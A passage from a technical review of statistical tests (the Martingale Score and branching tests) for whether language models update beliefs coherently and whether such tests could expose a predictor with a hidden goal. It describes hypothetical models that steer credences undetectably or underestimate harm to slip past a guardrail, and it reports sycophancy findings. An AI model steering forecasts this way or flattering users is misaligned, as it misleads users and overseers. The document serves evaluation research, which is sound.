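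However, a predictor with near-Bayesian accuracy can still steer considerably. In the running example, the predictor with a 10% pull toward 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.023 bits, close to Qwen2.5-7B's. A score that averages over all errors doesn't show whether they are scattered or all favour one answer.

Chlon and colleagues also trace much of the sensitivity to order to positional encoding, a signal that marks where each piece of text stands. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, receive this signal with their input. When the researchers changed the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example in the prompt appeared to occupy the same place, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers that they trained on coin tosses without positional encoding showed no sensitivity to order. Models need the signal for language, because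 "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog", but it can also make them violate exchangeability.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) works around the problem. It assumes Bayesian behaviour to separate kinds of uncertainty, but encourages generation that doesn't depend on order and filters out generated data that depart too far from Bayesian behaviour.

### Answering one question a hundred times

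In *From Drift to Coherence*, SongEun Kim and colleagues applied the test to multiple-choice questions rather than coin tosses, which are an unusual use of a language model. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to list 100 answers to the same question, one letter per line, and sampled each letter from the model's probabilities for the options. Because only a few letters were possible, they could read the model's exact probabilities at every line instead of estimating them from samples.

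On a common-sense question, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the burn-in period of a simulation, whose early output researchers discard. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) gives some theoretical support for treating the settled probabilities as meaningful. It shows that certain sequences can violate the martingale condition and still become exchangeable in the limit. Predictions for distant observations then approach those of a Bayesian posterior.

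A stable average over all lists doesn't rule out predictable drift within each list. Lists that start with A can keep moving toward A while lists that start with B keep moving toward B, and the two drifts can cancel out in the average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, so their main measure of drift compares the next answer with later ones after particular histories.

It is also unclear what the repeated answers are evidence of. Unlike a second patient's recovery, which is further evidence about a drug, a model's second answer adds no evidence about the question. The prompt also instructed the model not to condition on its previous answers. If the model followed this instruction perfectly, it would use the same probabilities on every line and the answer frequencies in every list would converge to them, so the martingale posterior would have no spread to represent uncertainty. The early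 drift might reflect uncertainty about the question or the way the model writes a list that is supposed to look random.

Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. The first was to put seed answers at the start of the list, which they obtained by asking the question normally in separate runs. The second was fine-tuning with a self-consistency loss. For a given question and history, they generated many continuations and averaged the predicted probabilities at an early position $k_1$ and a later position $k_2$, at most six answers ahead. The loss is

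$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\big[H(\hat p^{(k_2)}, \hat p^{(k_1)})\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure that is smallest, for a given later distribution, when the early one matches it. Training treats the later distribution as fixed and adjusts the model to bring the early one closer. Kim and colleagues prove that if every such pair of distributions is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the remaining violation is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

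Fine-tuning substantially reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on all three sets of questions, and adding seeds reduced it further. Accuracy and calibration changed less consistently, as in Llama's results on 200 common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the Brier score is the squared error of its probabilities. Lower is better for both.

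| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| List without seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| List with five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78% | 0.114 | 0.354 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

The list without seeds settled on answers that were right only half the time, while ordinary answers were right 78% of the time. So the stable distribution isn't a truer version of what the model first believed. Seeds restored the accuracy, perhaps because they come from ordinary answers that the model then imitates. They also reduced drift but made calibration worse here. The fine-tuned model with five seeds had the best calibration in this table, but Kim and colleagues report the accuracy of fine-tuned models only with seeds, so the effect of fine-tuning alone is unknown. On one set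 of general-knowledge questions, OLMo's list without seeds had the lowest calibration error of any method, 0.094, but also the lowest accuracy, 44%.

Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. The loss moves early answers toward later ones regardless of which are better, so it could also remove the visible drift from a model whose later answers favour a desired value.

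The early instability also appears in text longer than a single letter. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 repeatedly write pairs of solutions and answers to mathematics and science problems. They converted each pair into a vector representing its content. The average vector again shifted at first and then stabilized, and it stabilized sooner if the prompt included seed solutions.

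### Where a goal could show

Suppose that a model steers the drug company toward approving the new medicine. The probability of recovery for each missing patient should be 0.593, but the model uses 0.70 for all 25. It generates 17.5 recoveries on average instead of 14.8, which raises the drug's final recovery rate from about 60% to 65%. The generated outcomes for patient 51 and patient 100 have the same distribution, so the model passes the test. The company could detect the bias by comparing the model's first prediction with a simple Bayesian calculation, or by waiting for real patients.

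A model could also start near the honest value, where the company is most likely to check, and gradually raise the probability from 0.59 for the first missing patient to 0.81 for the last. It would invent the same number of recoveries, but the recovery rate would be about 0.11 higher in the second half of its patients than in the first, a difference of roughly eight standard errors with 200 continuations. The self-generated-data test is good at detecting a bias that grows with distance from the real data, but it cannot detect one that stays the same size.

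Such growth doesn't show that the model has a goal. Llama 2 and Mistral drifted toward 1 on coin tosses, where it is hard to think of a goal the drift would serve. The researcher can narrow down the causes by changing the labels. If using 1 for "ill" instead of "well" makes the invented patients get sicker over time, the model tends to write more 1s whatever they mean. If the patients still get healthier, the drift follows the meaning. The researcher can then swap the names of the two drugs without changing the data to see whether the drift favours one product. Even a drift that follows the product might come from the training text, for example if published trials of new drugs report more successes than failures.

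The same comparison would be useful for repeated answers. A researcher could ask politically sensitive questions and neutral ones of similar difficulty, then check whether the settled answers move toward one side only on the sensitive questions. The neutral questions are essential because the list format alone can change a model's answers.

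## Tests on language models as they reason and gather evidence

A language model's credences can change as it writes out its reasoning, reads the news or chooses experiments. Researchers can analyze these changes with the same statistics they use on human forecasters. Two studies that did so reached opposite conclusions. In one, models grew more committed to their first opinion as they reasoned, while in the other they overreacted to every batch of results.

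### Reasoning with nothing new to read

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on questions with two possible answers. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were disputed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step, and a judge model, usually GPT-4o, then read the steps and assigned a probability after each one.

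The Martingale Score is the slope $M$ in the regression

$$\Delta b = M\,b_{\text{prior}} + c + \text{error},$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the credence before a step and $\Delta b$ is the change. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With six models, three domains and three system prompts, they had 54 settings for step-by-step reasoning, and the score was positive in 51. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for disputed opinions.

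These slopes are for a single step. At a slope of 0.037, the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by about 0.022 in the first step. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the gap would grow from 0.60 to 0.86.

The average score varied little between prompts. It was 0.072 when the prompt told models to consider that they might be wrong, 0.075 with no system prompt, and 0.082 when the prompt told them to argue only for their existing belief. Surprisingly, the three negative scores all came from this last prompt, on paper acceptance. A model could produce a negative slope without being open-minded if it argued every paper toward the same verdict, because the credences furthest from that verdict would move the most.

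He et al. also had each model debate a copy of itself. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

### What a positive score means

The models received all their information at the start, so any change in credence came from reasoning. A reasoner that has had enough feedback on similar questions shouldn't be able to predict the direction of such changes on average. A positive score therefore means that the early credences were too moderate or the later ones too extreme.

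The slope can't distinguish reasoning that improves accuracy from reasoning that worsens it. Suppose reasoning moves credences of 0.7 to 0.8 and credences of 0.3 to 0.2, which gives a slope of 0.5. If the first group of claims comes true 80% of the time, the average squared error for that group falls from 0.17 to 0.16. If they come true only 60% of the time, it rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

He and colleagues therefore compared the scores with forecasting accuracy. Settings with a score near zero had an average squared error slightly below 0.25, the error a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. At a score of about 0.04, the error was above 0.25, which suggests that the later credences were too extreme. The association remained after they controlled for the model, prompt and reasoning method, but they didn't vary entrenchment by itself, so they go too far in calling the link causal. They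 found no link for paper acceptance, perhaps because conference decisions are unreliable.

### Whose credence the judge reports

The judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to give its own probability "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how convincing GPT-4o finds the reasoning, and the reasoning model might give a different probability if asked.

An ideal reader's credence does not drift predictably even when the writer is biased, as with the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. A reader who knew that models tend to argue for their first opinion would discount those arguments. A positive score may therefore show that the model reasons one-sidedly, that GPT-4o fails to discount one-sided reasoning, or both.

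The procedure may also let the judge's hindsight affect its answers. The judge receives the whole list of steps at once and fills in a probability for each, with instructions to consider only the current and earlier steps. If it doesn't follow these instructions perfectly, its early probabilities will already lean toward the later ones. Suppose an honest reasoner's credences vary across claims with a standard deviation of 0.2 and change at each step by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge's reading at each step includes 10% of the next change, the slope is

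$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^2}{0.2^2 + (0.1 \times 0.1)^2} \approx 0.022.$$

That is more than half the forecasting average. Other judge models' probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two human raters, on about twenty problems each, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. But this agreement doesn't rule out hindsight, because all the judges had the same task. Sending a separate request for each step, containing only the text so far, would rule it out.

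### Learning from experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best option in seven published datasets on proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, metal catalysts and solar-cell molecules. In each of ten rounds, a model chose three to ten experiments and then saw their recorded results. For a chemical reaction, it might choose a base, a solvent, a temperature and a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst).

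The researchers also varied how much the models could use their knowledge of chemistry. One prompt named the chemicals, another replaced their names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept their properties, and a third disguised the problem as a search over things like cars, animals and trees.

Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the model's reasoning in each round, the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. They did this for 13,484 reasoning traces from 1,350 searches on six of the datasets. They then calculated the Martingale Score and excess movement, which is how much more credences move than the fall in uncertainty justifies. The score was negative and excess movement positive at every step, with all three prompts. The first results moved credences about three times as far as later ones did. Both patterns suggest overreaction.

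### Noise that looks like overreaction

Measurement error alone can produce both patterns. Akke and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing this during a search for bugs in their analysis.

Let $\beta_t$ be the predictor's true credence and $b_t = \beta_t + \varepsilon_t$ the measured one, where the error $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from one step to the next. The measured change is

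$$\Delta b_t = \Delta\beta_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t.$$

The same error $\varepsilon_t$ raises the starting credence and lowers the change. If a judge reads a true credence of 0.50 as 0.56 and then reads the next one correctly, the credence seems to fall by 0.06 even though nothing happened. For a rational predictor, whose true changes are uncorrelated with its true credences, the measured slope in a large sample is

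$$M = -\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true credences. The numerator comes from the shared error, and the denominator is the variance of the measured credences.

Movement also increases, because each measured change contains two independent errors, which add $2\sigma^2$ to its expected square. The errors lower the measured uncertainty by $\sigma^2$ at both the start and the end of a period, so the expected reduction in uncertainty doesn't change. Excess movement is therefore too high by $2\sigma^2$ per step.

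A realistic amount of noise makes a large difference. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same news-reading forecaster twice on 500 questions, and its two probabilities differed by 0.06 on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, $\sigma$ is about 0.053 and $\sigma^2$ about 0.0028. With true credences that have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a perfectly rational forecaster would have a measured slope of

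$$\frac{-0.0028}{0.04 + 0.0028} \approx -0.066.$$

Its excess movement would be about 0.0057 per step, or 0.057 over ten steps. Total movement for a claim that starts at 0.3 should average 0.21, so the forecaster would seem to move 27% too much.

To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the credence from one step earlier:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b_t, b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t, b_{t-1})}.$$

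The error in $b_{t-1}$ doesn't appear in $\Delta b_t$ or $b_t$, so it no longer creates a false correlation. The correction for excess movement relies on two consecutive changes sharing one error with opposite signs. For a rational predictor, the product of the two changes therefore averages $-\sigma^2$. Multiplying this average by −2 gives an estimate of the false movement, which is then subtracted.

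They tested both corrections on simulated searches by a perfect Bayesian, with noise at about the level they estimated for the language models.

| Statistic | Prediction from the noise formula | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.040 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Both corrected values are indistinguishable from zero, as they should be. The language models still seemed to overreact after correction.

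The corrections assume that the errors are independent. If half of a judge's misreading carried over from each step to the next, the corrected slope for the rational forecaster above would still be about −0.017. The corrections also treat some real overreaction as noise. If a predictor jumps too far and returns to the right value one step later, its credences look the same as correct ones with a measurement error in the middle, so the corrected figures may understate such brief overreaction.

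### Why the two studies disagree

Independent noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the slope. With the noise and spread assumed above, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.11. But their judge reads a whole trace at once, so its errors probably carry over between steps, and noise may lower the slope by less than this. Hindsight, by contrast, raises the slope.

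| | He and colleagues | Akke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information between credences | None | Results of 3 to 10 experiments |
| What the judge reads | All steps of a trace together | One round at a time |
| Likely bias in the measured slope | Upward from hindsight, downward from noise | Downward from noise, which they correct |
| Slope | Positive in 51 of 54 settings | Negative at every step |

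Akke and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. They note that earlier work found entrenchment where models had rich prior knowledge and no new data, and overreaction where they had weak data and no useful prior knowledge. In their own experiment, models overreacted whether or not they could recognise the chemicals, so receiving new data seems to matter more than having rich prior knowledge.

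The disguised prompt also keeps chemical knowledge from producing the same mistake in every search, because it replaces the ligands with birds and the researchers shuffle the labels between searches. Such a shared mistake would make an honest Bayesian with a bad prior seem to overreact. All searches of one dataset have the same best combination, so if a model starts out confident in the wrong ligand, every search will push that credence down.

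A harder problem is that the judge, GPT-5-mini, may confuse plans with beliefs. A good experimenter tries different ingredients in each round, including some that probably aren't the best. If the judge treats "I'll test ligand 4 next" as confidence in ligand 4, sensible exploration will look like volatile belief. Akke and colleagues calculated a second set of credences from the experiments the models chose, which gave the same result but are even more exposed to this problem. In 35% of rounds, the judge gave its highest probability to an ingredient the model didn't select, which suggests that it doesn't always confuse the two.

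The two studies also used different models. DeepSeek R1 was much less entrenched than the other five models in the first study, and it was the only one its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The credences in the second study all came from reasoning models. The setting probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, but confirming this would require testing the same models on the same questions, with the same judge, both with and without new evidence.

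In the second study, the models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet they kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried. When Akke and colleagues gave models a statistical tool and removed the table of past results from the prompt, the models chose more uncertain options and their choices followed their stated intentions more closely. The table seems to have held the models' attention, so a gap between what a model says it will do and what it does may not mean that it is hiding its preferences.

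### Forecasts that follow the news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared how language models and human forecasters changed their forecasts after news. They collected 1,613 pairs, each with a Metaculus question and a related news item. They looked for new comments on a question, as a sign that something might have happened, and then searched for articles from the preceding week. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each made one forecast from the question alone and another from the question and the news item. The researchers compared each change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

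The models agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in only 22% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked directly for the direction instead of two probabilities, agreement reached 49% for the best model. For every model, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the crowd's rose after the news, by 0.021 to 0.024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models respond too little to news.

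Part of the gap comes from the design. The crowd's change covers the whole period since the question opened, while the model usually saw one news item. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't register a small change, so they could easily "stay the same" while the crowd moved by two points. If one item was too little, adding all the earlier ones should have raised agreement, but it fell from 35% to 32% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

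Lu and Zhang found a clearer violation of the martingale property. Their forecasters, built on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, searched 17.4 million news articles, kept the relevant ones and took the median of five forecasts. Without news, the forecaster based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the 500 questions an average probability of 0.33. With news, the average rose to 0.49, although only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", and the average squared error rose from 0.159 to 0.250.

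A wrong prior doesn't explain this rise, because a forecaster that starts at 0.33 when the true frequency is 0.15 should drift down as it learns. This forecaster seems to have treated the existence of coverage as evidence that the event would happen. Like Salow's reader of a believer's book, it should have expected to find articles about the topic and raised its forecast only if they were more favourable than expected.

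To isolate this effect, Lu and Zhang added to each question five invented articles that gave equal weight to both sides. Forecasts still rose by 0.029 to 0.070, depending on the forecaster. When they instead had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median, the squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.222.

Five invented articles that favoured "yes" raised the Qwen forecaster's probabilities by about 0.21, whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site. For these models, a branching test that changed only the name of the source would probably show almost no difference in their forecasts.

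Larger systems can err in the other direction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that, on markets that later resolved "yes", models given both news and market prices were generally less likely than the market to give high probabilities.

Forecasting agents choose their own searches and produce longer records. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs by advanced agents on 30 Polymarket questions and found that some agents overstated evidence or changed their probabilities without enough support. Runs with these errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as runs without them, so final accuracy was a poor guide to how an agent had updated.

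Chai and colleagues then built an agent that periodically writes down its current probabilities, evidence and remaining questions, and starts again from that summary. A second model scored each stretch of research on several criteria, including whether changes in probability followed from the evidence. Training on these scores, without using outcomes, reduced the average squared error on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.162 to 0.147. The summaries would also suit a recorded-sequence test, since the agent states its credence in each one, so testers don't have to infer it from the reasoning.

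### Counting the same report twice

All of these drifts can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal. One common cause is that reports often share a source, and a model that treats them as independent becomes too confident.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test in which two sources each make three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers vary how strongly the errors within a source depend on each other, from fully independent to exact copies. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so there is a single correct credence. A source's three reports should count as one if they are copies and as three if they are independent.

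| Degree of dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two middle levels. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. Haiku and Luna answered with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning, so the differences may come from the reasoning setting rather than the models themselves.

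Double counting causes a predictable drift. Suppose a predictor starts at 0.3, receives three copies of one report and gives them a weight of 2.91. The report will favour A with probability $0.3 \times 0.65 + 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.44$. The predictor's credence should then move to 0.443, or to 0.188 if the report is against A. It moves to 0.722 or 0.066 instead, and the average is

$$0.44 \times 0.722 + 0.56 \times 0.066 \approx 0.355.$$

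The drift of +0.055 is almost as large as the +0.06 from a 10% pull toward 0.9.

Telling a model to count each source once doesn't always help. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly and became less accurate, because they ignored good evidence. Shao and colleagues found that the instruction helped Haiku only when the reports were highly dependent.

In more natural text, the wording of the copies also affects how often models accept a claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. Two small models accepted far more of the claims when three outlets carried them instead of one, even with a note that the reports shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account. Without them, it accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones,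 although different wording doesn't make reports independent.

### Wrong weights on old and new information

A model can also count each report once and still weigh it badly against what it already believed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine their own answer with one that a tool or user suggests. In one of their examples, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. They describe the result as

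$$\text{new log odds} = w \times \text{old log odds} + \text{effect of the evidence}.$$

A Bayesian has $w = 1$. In nine models doing arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their original answer. It was higher when the suggestion came from a user than when the same value came from a tool.

With a weight below one on the prior, credences drift toward 1/2 as soon as any evidence arrives. At $w = 0.4$, a credence of 0.9 falls to about 0.71 before the evidence has any effect. This gives a negative Martingale Score, but underweighting the evidence barely changes the average. A model may also overreact to some evidence and underreact to the rest, as Augenblick and colleagues found in people. Akke and colleagues cite work that found language models also overreact to weak signals.

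Kawada and Kellis also found that a model may check an answer and then not use the result. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Deception would serve no obvious purpose on these problems, so a model that gives an answer it elsewhere calls wrong is not necessarily being deceptive.

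### Pleasing the user

Language models often move toward what a user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. Some movement is reasonable, since a person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares how a model responds when a third party holds a belief with how it responds when the user holds it. If a model's probability for A rises from 0.30 to 0.38 when a third party supports A, but to 0.45 when the user does, the extra 0.07 suggests sycophancy, unless the model has reason to think the user knows more. The paper also measures whether the user's view moves the model closer to the Bayesian answer or further away.

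*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly describes factual sycophancy as updating toward the user's belief more than that belief warrants as evidence. It found that methods for reducing sycophancy can make models less responsive to context in general, so the models may underreact to new evidence.

The Martingale Score is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it uses only the starting credence, not the user's opinion. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. He and colleagues tested it before the withdrawal and found a score of 0.070 on disputed opinions. The version they tested a week later scored 0.067, though with somewhat different prompts.

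The following table compares these causes with a pull. The predictor receives one report that is 65% reliable, except in the second row, where it receives three copies of that report. In the last row, the predictor updates correctly and then multiplies the odds of A by 1.3, either because the user favours A or because the predictor leans toward "yes".

| Cause | Average change from 0.3 | Average change from 0.7 |
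|---|---|---|
| 10% pull toward 0.9 | +0.060 | +0.020 |
| Three copies counted as 2.91 reports | +0.055 | −0.055 |
| Half the proper weight on the prior | +0.087 | −0.087 |
| Half the proper weight on the evidence | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| Extra credit for the user's view or for "yes" | +0.053 | +0.049 |

A researcher who tested only claims that start at 0.3 could mistake most of these for steering. Adding claims that start at 0.7 separates the pull from double counting and wrong weights, because those two errors cause drift in opposite directions from the two starting points. To separate the pull from sycophancy or a habit of saying yes (the last row), the researcher also has to change the user's stated opinion and, separately, reword the question so that "yes" means not-A. If the drift still goes toward the user's opinion or toward "yes" after these changes, sycophancy or a habit of saying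 yes is the likelier explanation. If it keeps favouring the same outcome, the researcher needs another explanation.

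## What passing these tests says about hidden goals

A failed test gives a researcher something to investigate, but a pass is harder to interpret because many kinds of steering leave the average credence unchanged. A pass is evidence against a hidden goal only if a predictor with such a goal would probably have failed. This matters most to people who hope to build powerful predictors without goals, since they need a way to check whether they have succeeded.

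### Why training might produce a predictor without goals

LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed into a system. Its *Goals Without Authors* traces this behaviour to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting results.

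To avoid both, Bengio and colleagues propose training a network from random starting weights to approximate one Bayesian posterior, $P_n = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is a broad prior and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ observations. Before training, software turns most texts into records of who said what. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes the observation that a certain website made this claim in 2025. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate question, which the predictor answers from all the evidence, so it learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. The effects of its answers do not influence its training. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing how accurate each version's forecasts were after release.

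The deployed system also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log odds of harm by a set threshold or more. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail would still raise the log odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers chose. They argue that for the harms they have in mind, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many occasions in a coordinated way. This coordination rarely arises by chance, and training doesn't reward it.

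Their theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

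$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were instead a million, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that the two quantities are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues rely largely on informal arguments to do so.

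### How much coordination danger requires

Bengio and colleagues show how rare dangerous predictors might be by imagining a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 risky turns in each conversation. For this to happen, the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

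But the errors could easily share a cause. A pull toward a target credence biases every answer, and it can be specified with only two numbers, the strength $\lambda$ and the target $\pi^*$. If 1% of predictors generally underestimated harm, as many as 1% might make all 10,000 errors.

The guardrail gives some protection against such a habit because it compares two estimates. Suppose the honest probability of harm is 10% if the system releases an answer and 5% if it doesn't, a difference of 0.75 in log odds. A predictor that cuts both by a fifth, to 8% and 4%, still shows a difference of 0.74, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer. For the answer to get through, the predictor must mainly underestimate the harm from releasing it, for example by giving 7% and 5%, a difference of 0.36. That error is more specific, but a tendency to underestimate the effects of one's own answers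 is still simple. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if dangerous errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

The argument also assumes that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail. This requires that the data contain enough information to recognise the hazards, and that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to a disaster. The paper states what the text-labelling software must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Training also involves asking the predictor what would happen if it gave various answers to a question. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes evaluating such counterfactuals accurately as an open problem.

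Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starts, group them into narrow bands by loss, and search the bands for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it, because the search might have missed them. Certifying the claim would require either a structural argument or a fair sample of the predictors at a given loss. A fair sample is hard to get because a network with random weights almost never predicts well, so the paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

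### What tests of updating could add

A branching test would be fairly simple to run on this predictor because it keeps no memory between queries and "learns" a piece of evidence only when someone includes it in the query. The exact posterior would pass the test, so a failure would show that training hasn't reached its target, but it wouldn't show why.

The branching test would be most useful on questions about harm, because it doesn't require outcomes. Researchers can score ordinary forecasts against what happened, but severe harms are rare and nobody wants to wait for one. Suppose the predictor's credence that an answer will lead to harm is 0.10, and its updates have a 20% pull toward zero. The expected change is then $0.2 \times (0 - 0.10) = -0.02$ rather than zero. The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ is the weakest evidence against simple errors like this one, which affect many answers at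 once.

A predictor that underestimates harm from the start can still pass these tests. As one example of a preference, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a classifier whose developers gave one answer double weight in training. It would behave as if it had doubled the prior odds of that answer, and tests of updating can't detect a biased prior.

These tests also can't detect a choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, but another part of Bengio and colleagues' argument addresses this. They imagine a counter that moves one step left or right on each turn. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate and passes a martingale test. A predictor steering the counter toward +5 might publish 75% at both −3 and +3. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a predictor with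 no preference between them that publishes 75% at −3 must publish 25% at +3. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. Comparing mirrored positions would expose the steering toward +5, but would miss steering toward zero, which is its own mirror image. They don't consider checking for consequence-invariance a practical test of a finished predictor, because the tester has to find a suitable symmetry first.

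### A pass as a likelihood ratio

The value of a pass depends on how much likelier it is without a hidden goal than with one:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no goal})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{goal})}.$$

If a predictor without a goal passes 95% of the time and one that pulls its updates toward a target passes 20% of the time, a pass is 4.75 times as likely from the predictor without a goal. A researcher who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the predictor was pulling its updates should lower that to 2.3% after a pass.

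But a predictor with a hidden goal may not bias its updates. Suppose only a fifth of such predictors do, and the rest steer in ways the test can't detect, so they pass as often as predictors without goals. The probability of a pass given a hidden goal is then $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.80$. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.19, and a pass lowers a 10% credence in a hidden goal only to 8.6%.

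Collecting more data would hardly help. Even if the test detected every pull, the ratio would be only $0.95/(0.8 \times 0.95) = 1.25$. In general, if a share $s$ of hidden goals would show up in the test, the ratio can't exceed $1/(1-s)$. The value $s = 1/5$ used here is a guess, and a better estimate of it would help more than a larger sample.

A failure may also be weak evidence of a hidden goal, since models drift for ordinary reasons such as counting one report twice. Suppose half of all predictors without goals have such a fault, and the test fails 80% of predictors that drift and 5% of those that don't. Then $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 42.5\%$ of predictors without goals fail, compared with 80% of predictors that pull toward a target, so the pull makes a failure less than twice as likely. Ruling out the ordinary causes first would make a failure stronger evidence.

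### How many branches a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an average drift of 0.02 on some topic. In each branch, the researcher takes a different claim, draws one message according to the model's own probabilities, shows it to a fresh copy, and compares that copy's credence with that of another copy that hasn't seen the message. The individual differences might have a standard deviation of about 0.15, for example if the message typically moves the credence by 0.10 and each answer has a random error of 0.08.

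The average of $n$ independent changes has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. A standard test reports a drift when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that cutoff, the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The number of branches is therefore

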